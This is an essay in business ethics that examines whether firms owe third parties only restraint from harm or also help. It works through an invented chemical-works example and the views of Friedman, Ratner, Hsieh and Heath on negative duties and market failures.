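# What Firms Owe to Third Parties: Not Harming and Helping

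## The question and its terms

A for-profit company affects people who never deal with it. Some gain from its presence and some lose. Others are in trouble that it could relieve but does not. Moral philosophers and business ethicists ask whether a firm must only avoid harming these outsiders or must also help them, and how much profit it must give up to do either. A better-known dispute is about whether managers should run a firm for its shareholders or for everyone with a stake in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Business Ethics* points out that this dispute is about a firm's ends, and that settling it would leave open which moral limits managers must respect in pursuing them.

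An invented example helps to keep the parts of the question separate. A chemical works earns £10m a year. Its workers spend their wages nearby, which brings local shops £3m. Its discharge into a river does £4m of damage to a town downstream, which a £1m filter would prevent. Then a flood that the works did not cause fouls the town's wells, and the works could supply clean water for £0.2m. It matters that the filter costs much less than the damage it would prevent, and that helping with the wells costs less than ceasing to harm the river.

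The shopkeepers and the townspeople are *third parties*, people whom a firm's conduct affects but who are not its owners, workers, customers or suppliers in the dealing at issue. A woman who lives in the town and has a job at the works can be both a worker, when the issue is her wages, and a third party, when the issue is the river. The shops' £3m is an *incidental benefit*, a good that results from self-interested conduct without being its aim (Adam Smith's "invisible hand" is the famous image for it). The town's £4m is an *externality*, the economists' word for a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction. The price that the works and its customers agree on for chemicals does not include the damage to the river.

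Calling that damage a *harm* means comparing the town's position with another it might have been in. In *Negative Duties, Positive Duties, and the “New Harms”*, Lichtenberg (2010) gives the usual comparison, in which someone who harms a person leaves her worse off than if he had not acted, whereas someone who merely fails to help her does not. The position used for comparison is the *baseline*, and the choice of baseline can affect whether something counts as a harm. Suppose the works has been discharging for thirty years. The discharge costs the town £4m compared with a clean river but nothing compared with last year's river, in which case a filter looks like a £4m gift. The same difficulty arises with the wells. If the baseline is the town just after the flood, a works that sends no water leaves people where they were. If the baseline is the town as it would be had the works helped, sending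 no water makes them worse off, and harming can no longer be distinguished from not helping. Shelly Kagan raised this last point against attempts to define doing harm by asking what would have happened had the agent reacted differently.

A *negative duty* is a duty not to harm others. A *positive duty* is a duty to help them or to supply what they need. The labels can mislead, because a negative duty may require action. To keep running without harming the town, the works would have to buy and install equipment. It could also meet its negative duty by shutting down, but that would not put clean water in the wells. There are at least two kinds of positive duty. A *duty of rescue* is owed to a particular person in grave danger whom one can help without unacceptable sacrifice. A *duty of beneficence* is a general duty to promote others' good, with some freedom over whom to help, when and how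 much. If the townspeople have nothing else to drink and the works is the only supplier within reach, supplying water looks like a duty of rescue. A gift to the town's library would fall under beneficence.

Lichtenberg observes that almost everyone accepts negative duties, while the existence of positive ones is controversial. She also identifies an asymmetry that is hard to deny. A bystander ought to rescue a child drowning in a pond, but he has a further reason to do so if he pushed the child in. Similarly, if the works itself had fouled the wells, its managers would have every reason they now have to send water, and one more. But that extra reason may be strong or weak compared with the others, and Lichtenberg warns that assuming the reasons for helping are weak begs the question. So even someone who is sure that there is a moral difference between harming and not helping needs a separate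 argument for how large it is.

### Doing, allowing and enabling

*Doing harm* is causing a harm through one's own conduct, as the works does with its discharge. *Allowing harm* is failing to prevent a harm one could have prevented, as the works would by doing nothing about the wells. *Enabling harm* is removing a barrier that would have stopped a harm coming from elsewhere. The works would enable harm if it levelled an old embankment on its land to make room for lorries, and the flood, which the embankment would have held back, reached the wells.

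Philippa Foot, whose work shaped much of the modern discussion, drew these lines by looking at the sequence of events that ends in the harm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, she held that an agent does harm by starting such a sequence or by keeping it going when it would have stopped, and allows harm by failing to halt it or by removing something that would have halted it. Foot therefore put the levelled embankment in the same class as the neglected wells. Warren Quinn and Jonathan Bennett count cases like the embankment as doing harm, because the harm comes about through something the agent did. Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland treat enabling harm as a separate category, with a moral weight between doing and allowing. They hold that people must give up more to avoid doing harm than to avoid enabling it, and more to avoid enabling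 it than to avoid merely allowing it.

The distinction between doing harm and allowing it seems to differ from the distinction between acting and not acting. In Foot's example, an actor who fails to turn up spoils the performance rather than merely allowing it to go badly. Similarly, a night shift that leaves a valve open poisons the river by failing to act. In Bennett's example, a donor telephones his attorney to cancel a payment that would have fed a starving child. He acts, yet he seems only to let the child die. If the managers of the works had ordered water tankers for the town and then phoned to cancel them, many people would likewise say that they had decided not to help. These verdicts are open to dispute, and those who count every removal of a barrier as doing rather than allowing will reject some of them, but the dispute is itself evidence that there are two distinctions.

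Intention does not separate doing harm from allowing it either. Nobody at the works wants a dirty river, but the managers foresee the damage as a side effect of making chemicals, and the works still does the harm. Similarly, a driver who runs someone over without noticing has still killed her. A person can also allow harm while intending it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who lets a child drown in order to inherit the child's fortune. In the same way, a property company that could cheaply repair the wells might leave them foul to buy the town's houses at a discount.

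"Doing harm" also doesn't mean "doing wrong". Killing in self-defence can be permissible, while a parent who merely lets a child starve does something appalling. If the operators of the works vent a tank into the river because it would otherwise explode and kill hundreds, they do harm, perhaps rightly. Hsieh (2017), in *The Responsibilities and Role of Business in Relation to Society*, grants that a firm harms a rival by drawing away its customers, but he compares the rival to a suitor who loses out in courtship, since ordinary morality lets people pursue their own interests in ways that deprive others of benefits they hoped for. It does not let them damage a competitor's factory. Wrongness should also stay out of the definition because, if doing harm were by definition worse than allowing it, the question whether it is worse would be trivial. In practice, people find the two hard to separate.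 Experiments published by Fiery Cushman and colleagues in 2008 suggest that a person's moral view of some conduct affects whether she classifies it as doing or allowing. This is a reason to be cautious about quick verdicts on firms, since many people have already made up their minds about them.

Refraining from harm is usually easier than helping, which may explain some of the appeal of the idea that only harming is forbidden. But throwing a life preserver takes a second, and it can be very hard to refrain from killing someone who has treated you appallingly. In the example, avoiding harm costs more than helping (£1m for the filter, £0.2m for the water), so anyone who thinks the filter is obligatory and the water optional cannot be relying on cost alone.

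### Permission, blame and law

"Was that wrong?" can mean several things, including whether the conduct is *permissible*, given the reasons for and against it, and whether the people responsible deserve *praise or blame*. The answers can differ. Quinn's example is citizens' right not to have their homes entered without permission. It takes less to override this right against the police than against other citizens, yet an unjustified police break-in is, if anything, worse than a neighbour's. How badly someone behaves in acting without justification depends far more on motive and expected harm than on how much it would take to justify the act. So it could take much weightier reasons to justify the discharge than to justify withholding the water, and a manager who withheld the water out of spite might still deserve as much blame as one who let the discharge continue out of carelessness. Similarly,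 the works is certainly permitted to pay wages that are then spent in local shops, but it does not follow that anyone at the works has earned credit for the shops' £3m.

Whether *the law should enforce* a duty is a separate question. Lichtenberg cites the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that a state may forbid its citizens to harm one another but may not compel them to help. Someone who agrees with him can still think the managers behave shamefully if they leave the town without water. Duties without legal force are common in business. The United Nations' 2011 Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights state that firms should respect human rights wherever they operate, whatever the local government does. Werhane (2015) notes in *Corporate Moral Agency and the Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* that no legal mechanism enforces these principles. A company can also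 be legally liable without being morally at fault, as when a court makes it pay for damage that nobody could reasonably have foreseen.

### Whether a firm can owe anything

Saying that a firm owes something to third parties assumes that a firm can have duties. People speak as if firms can have duties when they say that BP harmed the environment in the Gulf of Mexico, though they may only mean that certain people at BP did. In work that began in 1979, Peter French argued that a firm has an internal decision-making structure through which it causes events and acts intentionally, and he concluded that firms are full moral persons. He later gave up the claim that firms are persons but still held that they are moral agents. Manuel Velasquez denied that firms are moral agents, arguing that a corporation's acts come about through the acts of its members, so the members are responsible. In *Debunking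 Corporate Moral Responsibility* (2003), he traces a core argument for a separate corporate agent to an elementary mistake derived from the fallacy of division, the error of supposing that whatever is true of a whole must be true of its parts.

Christian List and Philip Pettit have the most developed reply, which starts from a voting puzzle they call the discursive dilemma. Suppose the works has three directors, who agree that it should fit the filter if, and only if, the discharge harms the town and the filter would work. One director believes both things. Another believes that the discharge does harm but that the filter would fail. The third believes that the filter would work but that the discharge is harmless. Each premise has majority support, but two of the three directors reject the conclusion. If the board wants its decisions to follow from its stated reasons, it will have to fit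 the filter anyway. The firm's judgement is then not simply the sum of its members' judgements. Since a firm can also weigh values when it chooses, List and Pettit regard it as responsible for the choice.

Pettit (2017), in *The Conversable, Responsible Corporation*, adds that firms can commit themselves in words. When authorised officers sign a loan agreement, shareholders cannot later claim that the officers mistook the company's intentions. He also answers the objection that a company is only a web of contracts, like a market, and that markets are not agents. Animals and trees both consist of cells, he replies, but the fact that trees are not agents does not show that animals are not. Pettit had argued earlier, in *Responsibility Incorporated* (2007), that whether a company is an agent matters because individual members may have excuses which the company lacks. Each engineer at the works,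 for example, might know about one pipe but not the total.

Werhane takes a middle position, that firms are not moral persons but have a "secondary" moral agency derived from the people who create and run them. She adds that companies' legal personhood is a convenience for cases like the Gulf spill, where no one could track down every person at fault, and implies nothing about their moral status. John Hasnas doubts that the debate matters much, because the public can regulate a firm, condemn its culture and make it pay restitution without first deciding that it is morally responsible.

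Hsieh avoids the dispute over corporate agency by placing the duty not to harm on managers as natural persons. The duty applies to every moral agent, and managers remain moral agents at work. "The works owes the town a filter" can then be shorthand for what its managers must do in running it. But if the duty rests only on individuals, there may be no one to answer for its breach in a case like that of the engineers, where nobody knows enough to be at fault. The approach also fits helping less well than harming. A manager can refuse, as a private person, to take part in poisoning a river, but the £0.2m for clean water would come out of the company's funds, and her own duty to help does not by itself show that she may spend them. Hsieh leaves room for a duty to aid people whose important interests are under threat, but does not work out how far it goes.

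### Four views

On the *negative-duties view*, firms' only duty to third parties is not to harm them, so the works must stop damaging the river but may decline to send water. Defenders of the *market failures approach*, chiefly Joseph Heath and Wayne Norman, hold that firms must not create or exploit conditions under which markets are inefficient, so the works must not save £1m by shifting a £4m cost on to people outside the sale. Those who hold the *positive-duties view* think that firms also owe third parties some help, in cases like that of the wells. Under *consequentialism*, only the total effects of conduct count, so harming is in itself no worse than failing to help, and the works should supply the water unless the £0.2m would do more good elsewhere.

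## The view that firms owe outsiders only restraint

The economist Milton Friedman is the usual spokesman for the view that firms owe outsiders nothing beyond restraint. In his 1962 book *Capitalism and Freedom*, he wrote that business has only one social responsibility, which is to increase its profits while staying within "the rules of the game", by which he meant "open and free competition without deception or fraud". His magazine article *A Friedman doctrine* (1970) repeats this statement and says that a company executive should do what the owners want. That will usually be to make as much money as possible while obeying society's basic rules, "both those embodied in law and those embodied in ethical custom".

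People who cite Friedman tend to leave out these limits. Elrick and Thies point out that the well-known slogan, that the social responsibility of business is to increase its profits, appears in those exact words only once in his writings, as the headline of the 1970 article. Hsieh notes that the 1970 wording, read strictly, gives managers two possible reasons to do more than the law requires, namely the owners' wishes and ethical custom. Most commentators still take Friedman to favour maximising shareholder value.

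It is less clear that Friedman's limits include a duty not to harm third parties. His three examples of "social" spending are holding down prices to fight inflation, hiring the long-term unemployed instead of better-qualified workers, and spending more on reducing pollution than the law requires or the company's interests justify. So if no law requires the chemical works to fit its £1m filter, he seems to treat the filter like a gift to the town library, unless ethical custom forbids polluting a neighbour's river. He does not specify what ethical custom includes.

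Yet Friedman's ideal of a free market counts against the discharge. In that market, he writes, nobody can coerce anyone else, and everyone who cooperates benefits or need not take part. The townspeople take no part in the sale of chemicals, but they cannot refuse the dirty water. Friedman accepts that politics must decide when unanimity is impossible, and he treats pollution control as a job for government. That leaves open what managers should do when the government has not acted.

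### The tax argument

Friedman's main argument against going further is about who pays. If managers have a real social responsibility as managers, they must sometimes act against the interests of the owners who employ them. Suppose the managers of the works send the town £0.2m of water and expect nothing back. The money comes from shareholders through lower returns, from customers through higher prices or from workers through lower wages. These people could have given money to the town themselves, so the managers exercise a separate responsibility only if they spend the money differently from how those people would have. Friedman concludes that the managers in effect levy a tax and decide how to spend it. In a democracy those are tasks for a government, whose legislature, executive and courts check one another. The manager would do the work of all three without having been elected. Shareholders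 are entitled to appoint him only because he is their agent, and that justification disappears once he acts as a civil servant.

Friedman also doubts that managers would pursue social goals well. Someone who knows how to run a company has no special knowledge of how to stop inflation, or of how much of the cost his own company should bear. If he tries, his shareholders may dismiss him and his customers may go elsewhere. Some people object that certain problems are too urgent to wait for politics. Friedman replies that these people have failed to persuade their fellow citizens and now want to get their way undemocratically. He says the same of activist shareholders who try to make other shareholders contribute to their causes against their will.

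The argument still allows many kinds of help. Managers may give away their own money. A sole proprietor may spend his firm's profits on the town, because they are his. People may set up a corporation to run a hospital, and its managers then have no duty to seek profit. A large employer in a small town may pay for local amenities if that attracts workers or reduces theft, although Friedman calls it hypocritical to describe this as social responsibility. So the works could send the water if its owners wanted it to, or if the goodwill was worth £0.2m.

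The comparison with taxation has problems. Taxpayers cannot dismiss the tax collector, whereas Friedman expects shareholders to dismiss a manager who gives away their money. More seriously, he assumes that the town has no claim to the water. A manager who pays the company's debts reduces the shareholders' returns without taxing them, because they had no right to keep that money. The same is true of paying for the filter if the townspeople have a right to an undamaged river, since owners cannot authorise an agent to do what they may not do themselves. But if the townspeople also have a claim to help when their wells fail, sending water is paying a debt too. Friedman has a good case against managers who give money away at their own discretion. He does not show which payments are discretionary, so a defender of the negative-duties view needs some other reason to hold that the firm owes the town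 the filter but not the water.

### Function and autonomy

One such reason starts from what companies are for. In *Corporations and Human Rights*, the lawyer Steven Ratner (2001) argued for more corporate duties, at a time when some international lawyers held that only states, and perhaps individuals, could have obligations under international law. But he thought it a mistake simply to transfer a state's duties to companies. Only a state can secure certain rights, such as the right to confront one's accusers at a trial. A company can still help violate the right to a fair trial, for example by giving a prosecutor false evidence against a union activist. A state governs everyone on its territory, and one of its central purposes is to improve their situation. A company has to stay profitable, and its ties are to particular people. Ratner pictures circles that widen from its employees to their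 families, to the people living around a plant and eventually to the whole country. Other things being equal, the company's duties weaken with each step outwards.

He concludes that in most cases a company's duties are negative, together with "those positive measures clearly necessary to effect them". It must train its security guards, for instance, because training is closely linked to preventing torture, but it has no duty to promote human rights in the country at large. He summarises a company's duties as a direct function of its capacity to harm human dignity. In one of his cases, which resembles the chemical works, a company poisons the only drinking water of a neighbouring area, and the right to health would seem to oblige it to prevent the damage or respond to it. *Beyond a Corporate Responsibility to Respect?* (Bilchitz, 2026) reports that international arbitrators in the *Urbaser*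 case of 2016 similarly recognised a corporate duty to avoid harming fundamental rights but no duty to provide water to people who lack it. The United Nations framework on business and human rights rests on a similar contrast. *Do Corporations Have Human Rights Obligations?* (Hsieh, 2021) quotes the framework's description of companies as "specialized economic organs, not democratic public interest institutions".

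Ratner allows exceptions. A mining or timber company that controls territory much as a state does has duties closer to a state's, and companies have some duty to protect the welfare of those closest to them, such as employees. These duties come from a company's power over people or its closeness to them, and it is not obvious why either should never create a duty to help a neighbouring town. The fact that firms are not states shows only that their duties may differ. A passer-by does not have all the duties of a fire brigade, but he should still raise the alarm if he sees a fire. Ratner also stopped where he did partly because he thought anything further would ask too much while the idea of corporate human rights duties was new. That may have been sensible advice to lawmakers in 2001, but it has little bearing on what firms owe morally.

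Bilchitz reconstructs a more general argument from autonomy, though he rejects it. On this argument, every adult has an important interest in choosing and following his own course of life, and is presumed free to do as he likes unless he prevents others from following theirs. A duty to help others secure their rights would intrude too far on this freedom, so people have duties not to harm one another but, as a rule, no duties to help. A company is a vehicle through which shareholders pursue their economic goals, so it too should be free to seek profit as long as it harms nobody.

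This gives a reason for distinguishing harming from not helping. Someone who must avoid harming others can usually still choose among many ways of living, whereas someone who had to relieve every need he could might never have time for his own plans. But this worry is about large or open-ended duties, and it hardly applies to a single delivery of water, which would interfere less with the owners' plans than the filter would. John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* is a classic source for the presumption of freedom, but Bilchitz observes that Mill accepted some positive duties in the same chapter. Bilchitz's own reply begins from the point that people need food and other necessities before they can exercise autonomy. One may also wonder how much of a person's interest in running her own life passes to a company in which she holds shares, since someone who owns a small part of the works through a pension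 fund may not know that it exists.

### Hsieh's "back to basics"

Hsieh relies on fewer controversial premises. He wants standards that managers can apply whatever the local law permits, and that people with different values in different countries could accept. He begins with the duty not to harm because it is widely accepted. Since he places this duty on managers as individuals, he needs neither a theory of corporate agency nor a theory of the purpose of business. People who think companies exist to enrich their shareholders and people who think they exist to serve society can agree that managers may not poison a river. And because the duty does not depend on legislation, poisoning the river would be wrong even in a country with no pollution rules, the case in which Friedman's position is least certain.

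Hsieh next argues that, on most views other than strict consequentialism, ordinary morality leaves people considerable room for their own projects and is less demanding about positive action than about restraint. He adds that business has value even when managers do not aim at the general welfare. A company that sells genetic tests, for example, gives its customers more choice and more control over their lives, even if the results make some of them anxious. Firms also give people access to a livelihood that need not depend on status or personal connections. So a manager who runs a useful business and harms nobody has not neglected the main part of what morality requires.

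Almost everyone agrees that firms must not harm people, which makes that principle a good place to start. But this agreement doesn't justify stopping there, because the claim that firms owe outsiders nothing more is just as contentious as its denial. Hsieh therefore appeals to political legitimacy instead to limit what firms should do beyond avoiding harm.

A multinational company that had to protect people's rights against violations by others, as well as respect those rights itself, would have to make other parties meet their obligations. Hsieh draws on the legal scholar Samantha Besson's account of jurisdiction, on which a state has effective power over its subjects, claims to give them reasons to obey and calls on them to comply. A company has no such standing, and there would be no formal way to hold it to account. Companies ought to be subject to states rather than take over their authority.

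Even if firms owe outsiders only restraint, they may not mistreat them. In *Business Responsibilities for Human Rights* (2017), Hsieh defends the view that human rights duties fall primarily on states. His critic Denis Arnold had objected that this view would leave firms free to pay women less than men for equal work or to neglect the safety of poor workers. Hsieh holds that firms and their managers still have responsibilities in relation to human rights, which he grounds in ordinary morality.

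Hsieh also applies the legitimacy argument to gifts. In 2012 General Electric gave $18m to a nonprofit organisation that trained teachers to use the Common Core, a set of school standards that 46 American states had adopted but that remained controversial. Friedman would ask whether the shareholders had agreed to pay, but Hsieh's questions would remain even if they all had. He asks whether a company should help decide what schools teach or wait until legislatures have decided, and whether putting so much money behind one side of a public question is compatible with equal citizenship. He also asks whether the managers are substituting their judgement for the state's, and whether the government might spend less as a result, a worry that is greater when a company works hard to minimise its own taxes. The same questions arise for a sole proprietor, whom Friedman left free to spend as he pleased.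 Hsieh acknowledges that many of them also arise for private philanthropy in general, and he does not try to answer them.

The legitimacy argument is strong against private law enforcement and has some force against private school policy, but it barely applies to the case of the wells. Managers who send tankers of clean water do not command or overrule anyone. It would be different if they ran the town's water supply for ten years and decided which streets to connect. A firm can help a great deal without governing, which fits with Hsieh's allowance for a duty to aid people in serious need. Of the writers usually associated with the negative-duties view, Friedman may ask for less than a duty not to harm, while Ratner and Hsieh both allow for something more.

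### How much restraint can demand

Restraint can be expensive for a firm that handles dangerous materials. To avoid polluting, the managers of the works have to test the river, inspect the valves, keep enough people on the night shift, adopt a policy on who may shut down the plant and pay for repairs in bad years as well as good ones. These are positive actions, but they are meant to keep the works from doing harm, so they fall under Ratner's "positive measures clearly necessary". The UN Guiding Principles likewise treat such action as part of avoiding harm. It is hard to say where these precautions should end. Almost any activity carries some risk of harming someone, and Hsieh points out that if people had a claim against every such risk, almost everything would be impermissible. He leaves the problem of permissible risk unsolved.

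In *Does Global Business Have a Responsibility to Promote Just Institutions?*, Hsieh (2009) drew on John Rawls's *The Law of Peoples* to argue that multinationals should promote well-ordered social and political institutions in host countries that lack them. He grounded this responsibility in the negative duty not to cause harm. If the derivation works, a duty of restraint can also require companies to help build courts and ministries.

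Any such derivation needs a premise connecting bad institutions to harm done by the firm. Suppose the works operates in a country with no pollution inspectors, where a rich defendant can bribe the judge. Then nobody outside the company measures the discharge, and the people downstream can neither stop it nor recover their losses. Even well-meaning managers will make mistakes that no one corrects. If they cannot run the works harmlessly under these conditions but could under better ones, then supporting inspectors and honest courts looks like an extension of fitting the filter.

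Often, though, the managers could avoid the harm in some other way, such as by adopting a stricter country's pollution limits, paying independent inspectors and agreeing to binding arbitration with the town. If these steps prevented the harm, the duty not to harm would give the managers no further reason to reform the courts. If the steps were not enough, the company could leave, since the duty does not require it to operate there. A company that stays where it cannot otherwise avoid doing harm must therefore support the institutions that would let it avoid harm, which might include a water inspectorate. It would not have to support well-ordered institutions in general, and a firm with a harmless office in the same country's capital would not have the duty at all, however much good it could do.

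In his 2016 presidential address to the Society for Business Ethics, published in 2017, Hsieh mentions another reason for supporting institutions, which is that they make business possible. This reason applies to the harmless office too, but it rests on reciprocity, so anyone who accepts it adds a positive duty to the negative one rather than deriving it from the negative one. Promoting institutions is also in some tension with the argument from legitimacy, because a foreign company that tries to improve a country's courts comes closer to governing than one that sends water to a town. Hsieh discussed the charge of unjustified interference in 2009, but in the later address he still listed as an open question whether some states are so weak that companies should take on tasks normally reserved for states.

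So the negative-duties view can require a lot of spending and still differ from its rivals. If the works switched to a process with no discharge, its managers could stop testing the river. The town would still need water and they could still supply it, but this view would allow them to decline. The positive-duties view would not, and consequentialism usually would not either.

The difference from the market failures approach is clearer if the filter costs £6m, more than the £4m of damage it would prevent. Fitting it would then be inefficient. But the townspeople never agreed to put up with a damaged river so that other people could have cheaper chemicals, and the works could still pay for the filter out of its £10m. On a strict reading of the duty not to harm, the works would have to fit the filter or stop the discharge in some other way, unless the town agreed to accept compensation.

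## The view that duties follow from what justifies markets

If the filter cost £6m, many economists would advise the works to leave it out. Their advice rests on an old argument for letting people seek profit, which is that other people benefit. In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith described how someone who intends only his own gain may promote "an end which was no part of his intention". Bernard Mandeville had earlier made a similar argument in *The Fable of the Bees*, a poem about a hive that prospers through fraud, luxury and pride and would be ruined by virtue. Hsieh observes that these are different claims. Smith's argument doesn't require anyone to do wrong, since people can look after themselves without lying or stealing. Mandeville credited the vices themselves with the good results, though only when they were "by Justice lopt and bound".

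The incidental benefits can be very large. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the economist William Nordhaus estimated how much of the value of innovation goes to innovators by comparing profits in American non-farm business between 1948 and 2001 with productivity growth. A firm that finds a cheaper way to make something can keep the saving as extra profit until competition forces it to lower its prices. Nordhaus estimated that innovators at first kept about 7% of the value of an innovation, and judged that this extra profit shrank by about a fifth each year. By these estimates, innovators kept about 2.2% of the total value over time, and most of the rest went to consumers.

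The estimate is an average for a whole economy, so it does not show that any particular firm does more good than harm, and productivity statistics exclude damage like that to the river. Many of the people who gain are customers rather than third parties, although someone who buys a cheap imitation from a rival never deals with the innovator. Still, if the estimate is roughly right, a society that stopped profit-seeking innovation would lose far more than the innovators would.

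### From efficiency to duties

Heath uses this justification of profit-seeking to set limits on it. He starts from *Pareto efficiency*. A distribution of goods is Pareto-efficient if nobody could become better off without someone else becoming worse off. A change is a *Pareto improvement* if at least one person gains and nobody loses. As Endörfer and Larue (2022) explain in *What's the Point of Efficiency?*, Heath thinks efficiency is less controversial than equality because making shares more equal usually means that someone loses.

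In 1954 Kenneth Arrow and Gerard Debreu proved that a market in which everyone pursues their own interest will reach a Pareto-efficient outcome if it meets certain very strict conditions. Among other things, there must be a market for everything people care about, transactions must cost nothing to arrange, no buyer or seller may be big enough to influence prices, buyers must know as much as sellers, and nobody may impose costs on outsiders, as polluters do. Under these conditions, competition moves each price to the level at which supply equals demand, and the price then reflects what else people could have produced with the same resources.

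On Heath's account, firms may seek profit because doing so helps bring about efficient outcomes. When one of the conditions for perfect competition does not hold and the outcome is inefficient, economists call this a *market failure*. A firm that profits from such a failure cannot defend itself by appealing to the benefits of markets, because it is undermining those benefits. Governments should correct market failures where they can, but laws are imprecise and enforcing them costs money. Where the law falls short, Heath wants managers to behave as if their markets were perfectly competitive. In *Professionalism, Agency, and Market Failures*, von Kriegstein (2016) puts the idea roughly as a legal and moral duty for managers to obey existing laws, and a moral duty to obey the laws that should exist.

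*Between Market Failures and Justice Failures* (Blunden 2021) reproduces the ten rules Heath drew up on this basis. Firms must minimize negative externalities. They must compete only through price and quality, treat price levels as given, and not put up barriers to new competitors or use the profits from one product to drive rivals out of the market for another. They must reduce the gap between what they know and what their customers know, and must not act opportunistically towards customers or other firms, or exploit the fact that ownership is spread among many people. They must not seek tariffs or other protection, or oppose regulation that would correct a market failure.

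Heath's earlier summary of these duties as a ban on profiting from market failure is too broad. Von Kriegstein points out that a new company that undercuts an overpriced industry profits from a market failure while helping to end it.

### Dirty rivers and lower prices

The discharge breaks the rule about externalities. Leaving out the filter saves the works £1m a year and costs the town £4m, a net loss of £3m. If the town paid the works £2m to fit the filter, the works would be £1m ahead and the town £2m ahead. But thousands of townspeople would have to organise themselves and agree on who pays what. Heath's rule requires the works to fit the filter without waiting for such a deal.

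Efficiency alone does not explain why the works should pay. The filter yields the same net gain of £3m whoever buys it, and Ronald Coase argued that harms like this are reciprocal, since stopping the discharge would hurt the works. Heath can reply that the price of chemicals ought to cover the full cost of making them, which it will not if the town pays for the filter. Many people would say more simply that the works should pay because it is doing the damage.

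Now suppose that a rival finds a cheaper process and cuts its prices. The works has to match the cut, so it earns £2m less from the same sales, a loss of twice the price of the filter. It is a third party because it has no dealings with the rival. But its customers pay £2m less, so the loss is a transfer rather than waste. If the lower price also leads people to buy more chemicals, there is a further gain.

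Economists call an effect like this, which reaches people through prices, a *pecuniary externality*. They treat it differently from pollution because it does not make the market less efficient. Endörfer and Larue note that even a perfectly competitive market necessarily has pecuniary externalities, since falling prices hurt sellers and rising prices hurt buyers. Preventing these effects would also do harm. If chemical companies agreed to keep their prices up, others would think chemicals were scarcer than they are and put money and labour in the wrong places.

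A harm that causes no inefficiency can still be terrible for the person who suffers it. Endörfer and Larue imagine Ann, who grows red apples and has no savings, and Bob, who grows blue ones. Red apples go out of fashion, their price collapses, and Ann loses her only income and starves. Nobody has exploited a market failure. The distribution is Pareto-efficient both before and after the change, so Heath cannot say that a gain in efficiency outweighed her death.

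He can say that the state should have supported Ann. The second theorem of welfare economics holds that, given the right initial distribution of assets, a competitive market could reach any efficient outcome, including ones in which she eats. Endörfer and Larue answer that the taxes needed to save her may cost Bob more than he gained from the market. Efficiency looked uncontroversial because everyone gained, but in that case Bob would be worse off overall. They conclude that there is a strong moral reason against market transactions that severely harm third parties.

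But it is hard to see who should have acted differently in the market. Bob sold blue apples and shoppers bought what they liked. If they had a duty to keep Ann in business, anyone thinking of changing grocers would have a similar duty to their current grocer. People seem to have done wrong by letting her starve, which would have been just as wrong if hail had destroyed her crop. The example supports a duty to help people who are ruined more than a duty to protect them from price changes.

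### Beating a rival

Inflicting a loss is not permissible just because the loss is a transfer, since pickpocketing also transfers money. So there must be some other reason why a company may set out to take its rivals' customers.

Heath argues in *An Adversarial Ethic for Business* (2007) that competition gives people a partial exemption from everyday morality. Much of that morality, he thinks, exists to stop people from making themselves collectively worse off. Each subway passenger would like to leave his newspaper behind, but if everyone does, they all travel in a dirty carriage, so a rule against littering benefits everyone. Competitors face the same kind of problem. If one runner trains for four hours a day instead of three, the others have to follow, and the most talented may well win anyway. The runners would be better off if they all agreed to take it easy, just as firms would be better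 off if they all agreed to keep prices high. Society deliberately leaves these problems unsolved because spectators and customers benefit. The owner of a petrol station therefore need not ask how she would like it if the station across the street cut its prices.

Heath accepts that the losing firm is harmed. Drawing on the work of Arthur Applbaum, he holds that harming a competitor would be wrong if the wider benefits of competition did not outweigh the harm. He uses the same test to set the limits of the exemption. In sport, for example, competition can lead athletes to train, which usually improves their health, or to take steroids, which damages it. Similarly, in 1994, shortly after Hungary privatised its food production, some paprika manufacturers improved the spice's colour by adding ground-up old paint, much of it containing lead. Others had to do the same to keep up, and an epidemic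 of lead poisoning followed. Heath also expects firms to show something like sportsmanship, so they should not exploit loopholes in the rules or start to cheat because a rival has.

Hsieh thinks no exemption is necessary, because everyday morality does not require people to cooperate whenever cooperation would benefit the group. He compares firms that win customers from one another to rival suitors. He thinks it would be odd to defend the suitors' rivalry by citing its benefits to the rest of society, and he sees no more need to defend the firms' competition that way.

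The two accounts agree about most cases but not all. Suppose the works spends £1m on advertisements to attract a rival's customers, the rival spends £1m to win them back, and the customers learn nothing. This competition has no benefits to outweigh the losses, so Heath should object to it. For Hsieh it may be as innocent as two suitors buying flowers. Hsieh explains more naturally why a company may not blow up a competitor's factory, which would be wrong even if it made the market more efficient. Heath better explains what is wrong with fixing prices. People in ordinary life often agree not to compete, so we need some idea of what markets are for to see why two chemical companies should not. Neither account helps the works to justify the discharge, since the townspeople are not competing with it.

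### When somebody loses

Hsieh's main objection to efficiency as a standard is that it often fails to rank one situation above another. If a government bans a harmful product, consumers may gain but the sellers lose, so neither situation is a Pareto improvement on the other. If the works fits the filter at its own expense, the town gains £4m but the works loses £1m, so again neither situation is a Pareto improvement. Jeffrey Moriarty has argued that Heath in fact relies on a looser standard, *Kaldor–Hicks efficiency*. A change meets this standard if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers, whether or not they actually do. The filter meets it because the town could pay the works £1m and still be £3m better off.

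Blunden defends Heath with the example of a monopoly. A monopolist loses when competitors arrive, but the reason for letting them in is to make many more exchanges possible, each of which benefits both sides. The aim is still to have as many Pareto improvements as possible, even if changing the rules creates a loser. This is a fair answer about monopolies, but it works less well for the river, because the townspeople are not trying to buy anything. If the works should pay for the filter, the reason is either that the total gain is larger than the loss, which brings Heath's view close to consequentialism, or that the town has a claim not to have its river damaged, which is what a defender of the negative-duties view would say.

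### Real markets

Heath agrees that no real market meets the conditions of the theorem. A more serious problem is that once one condition fails, meeting more of the others may make the outcome less efficient. Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed this in 1956, and economists call it the *general theory of second best*. Suppose the works is a monopoly that keeps its output low to keep its prices high, and therefore discharges less. If new competitors ended the monopoly, chemicals would be cheaper and the river dirtier, and the town might lose more than the buyers gained.

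Steinberg (2017), in *The Inapplicability of the Market-Failures Approach in a Non-Ideal World*, argues that the approach fails because real markets differ from the ideal one. Blunden replies that correcting a market failure usually increases efficiency, and that it is unreasonable to expect rules in applied ethics to hold without exception. He adds that governments tend to maintain monopolies anyway in the industries where competition would work worst, such as roads and sewers.

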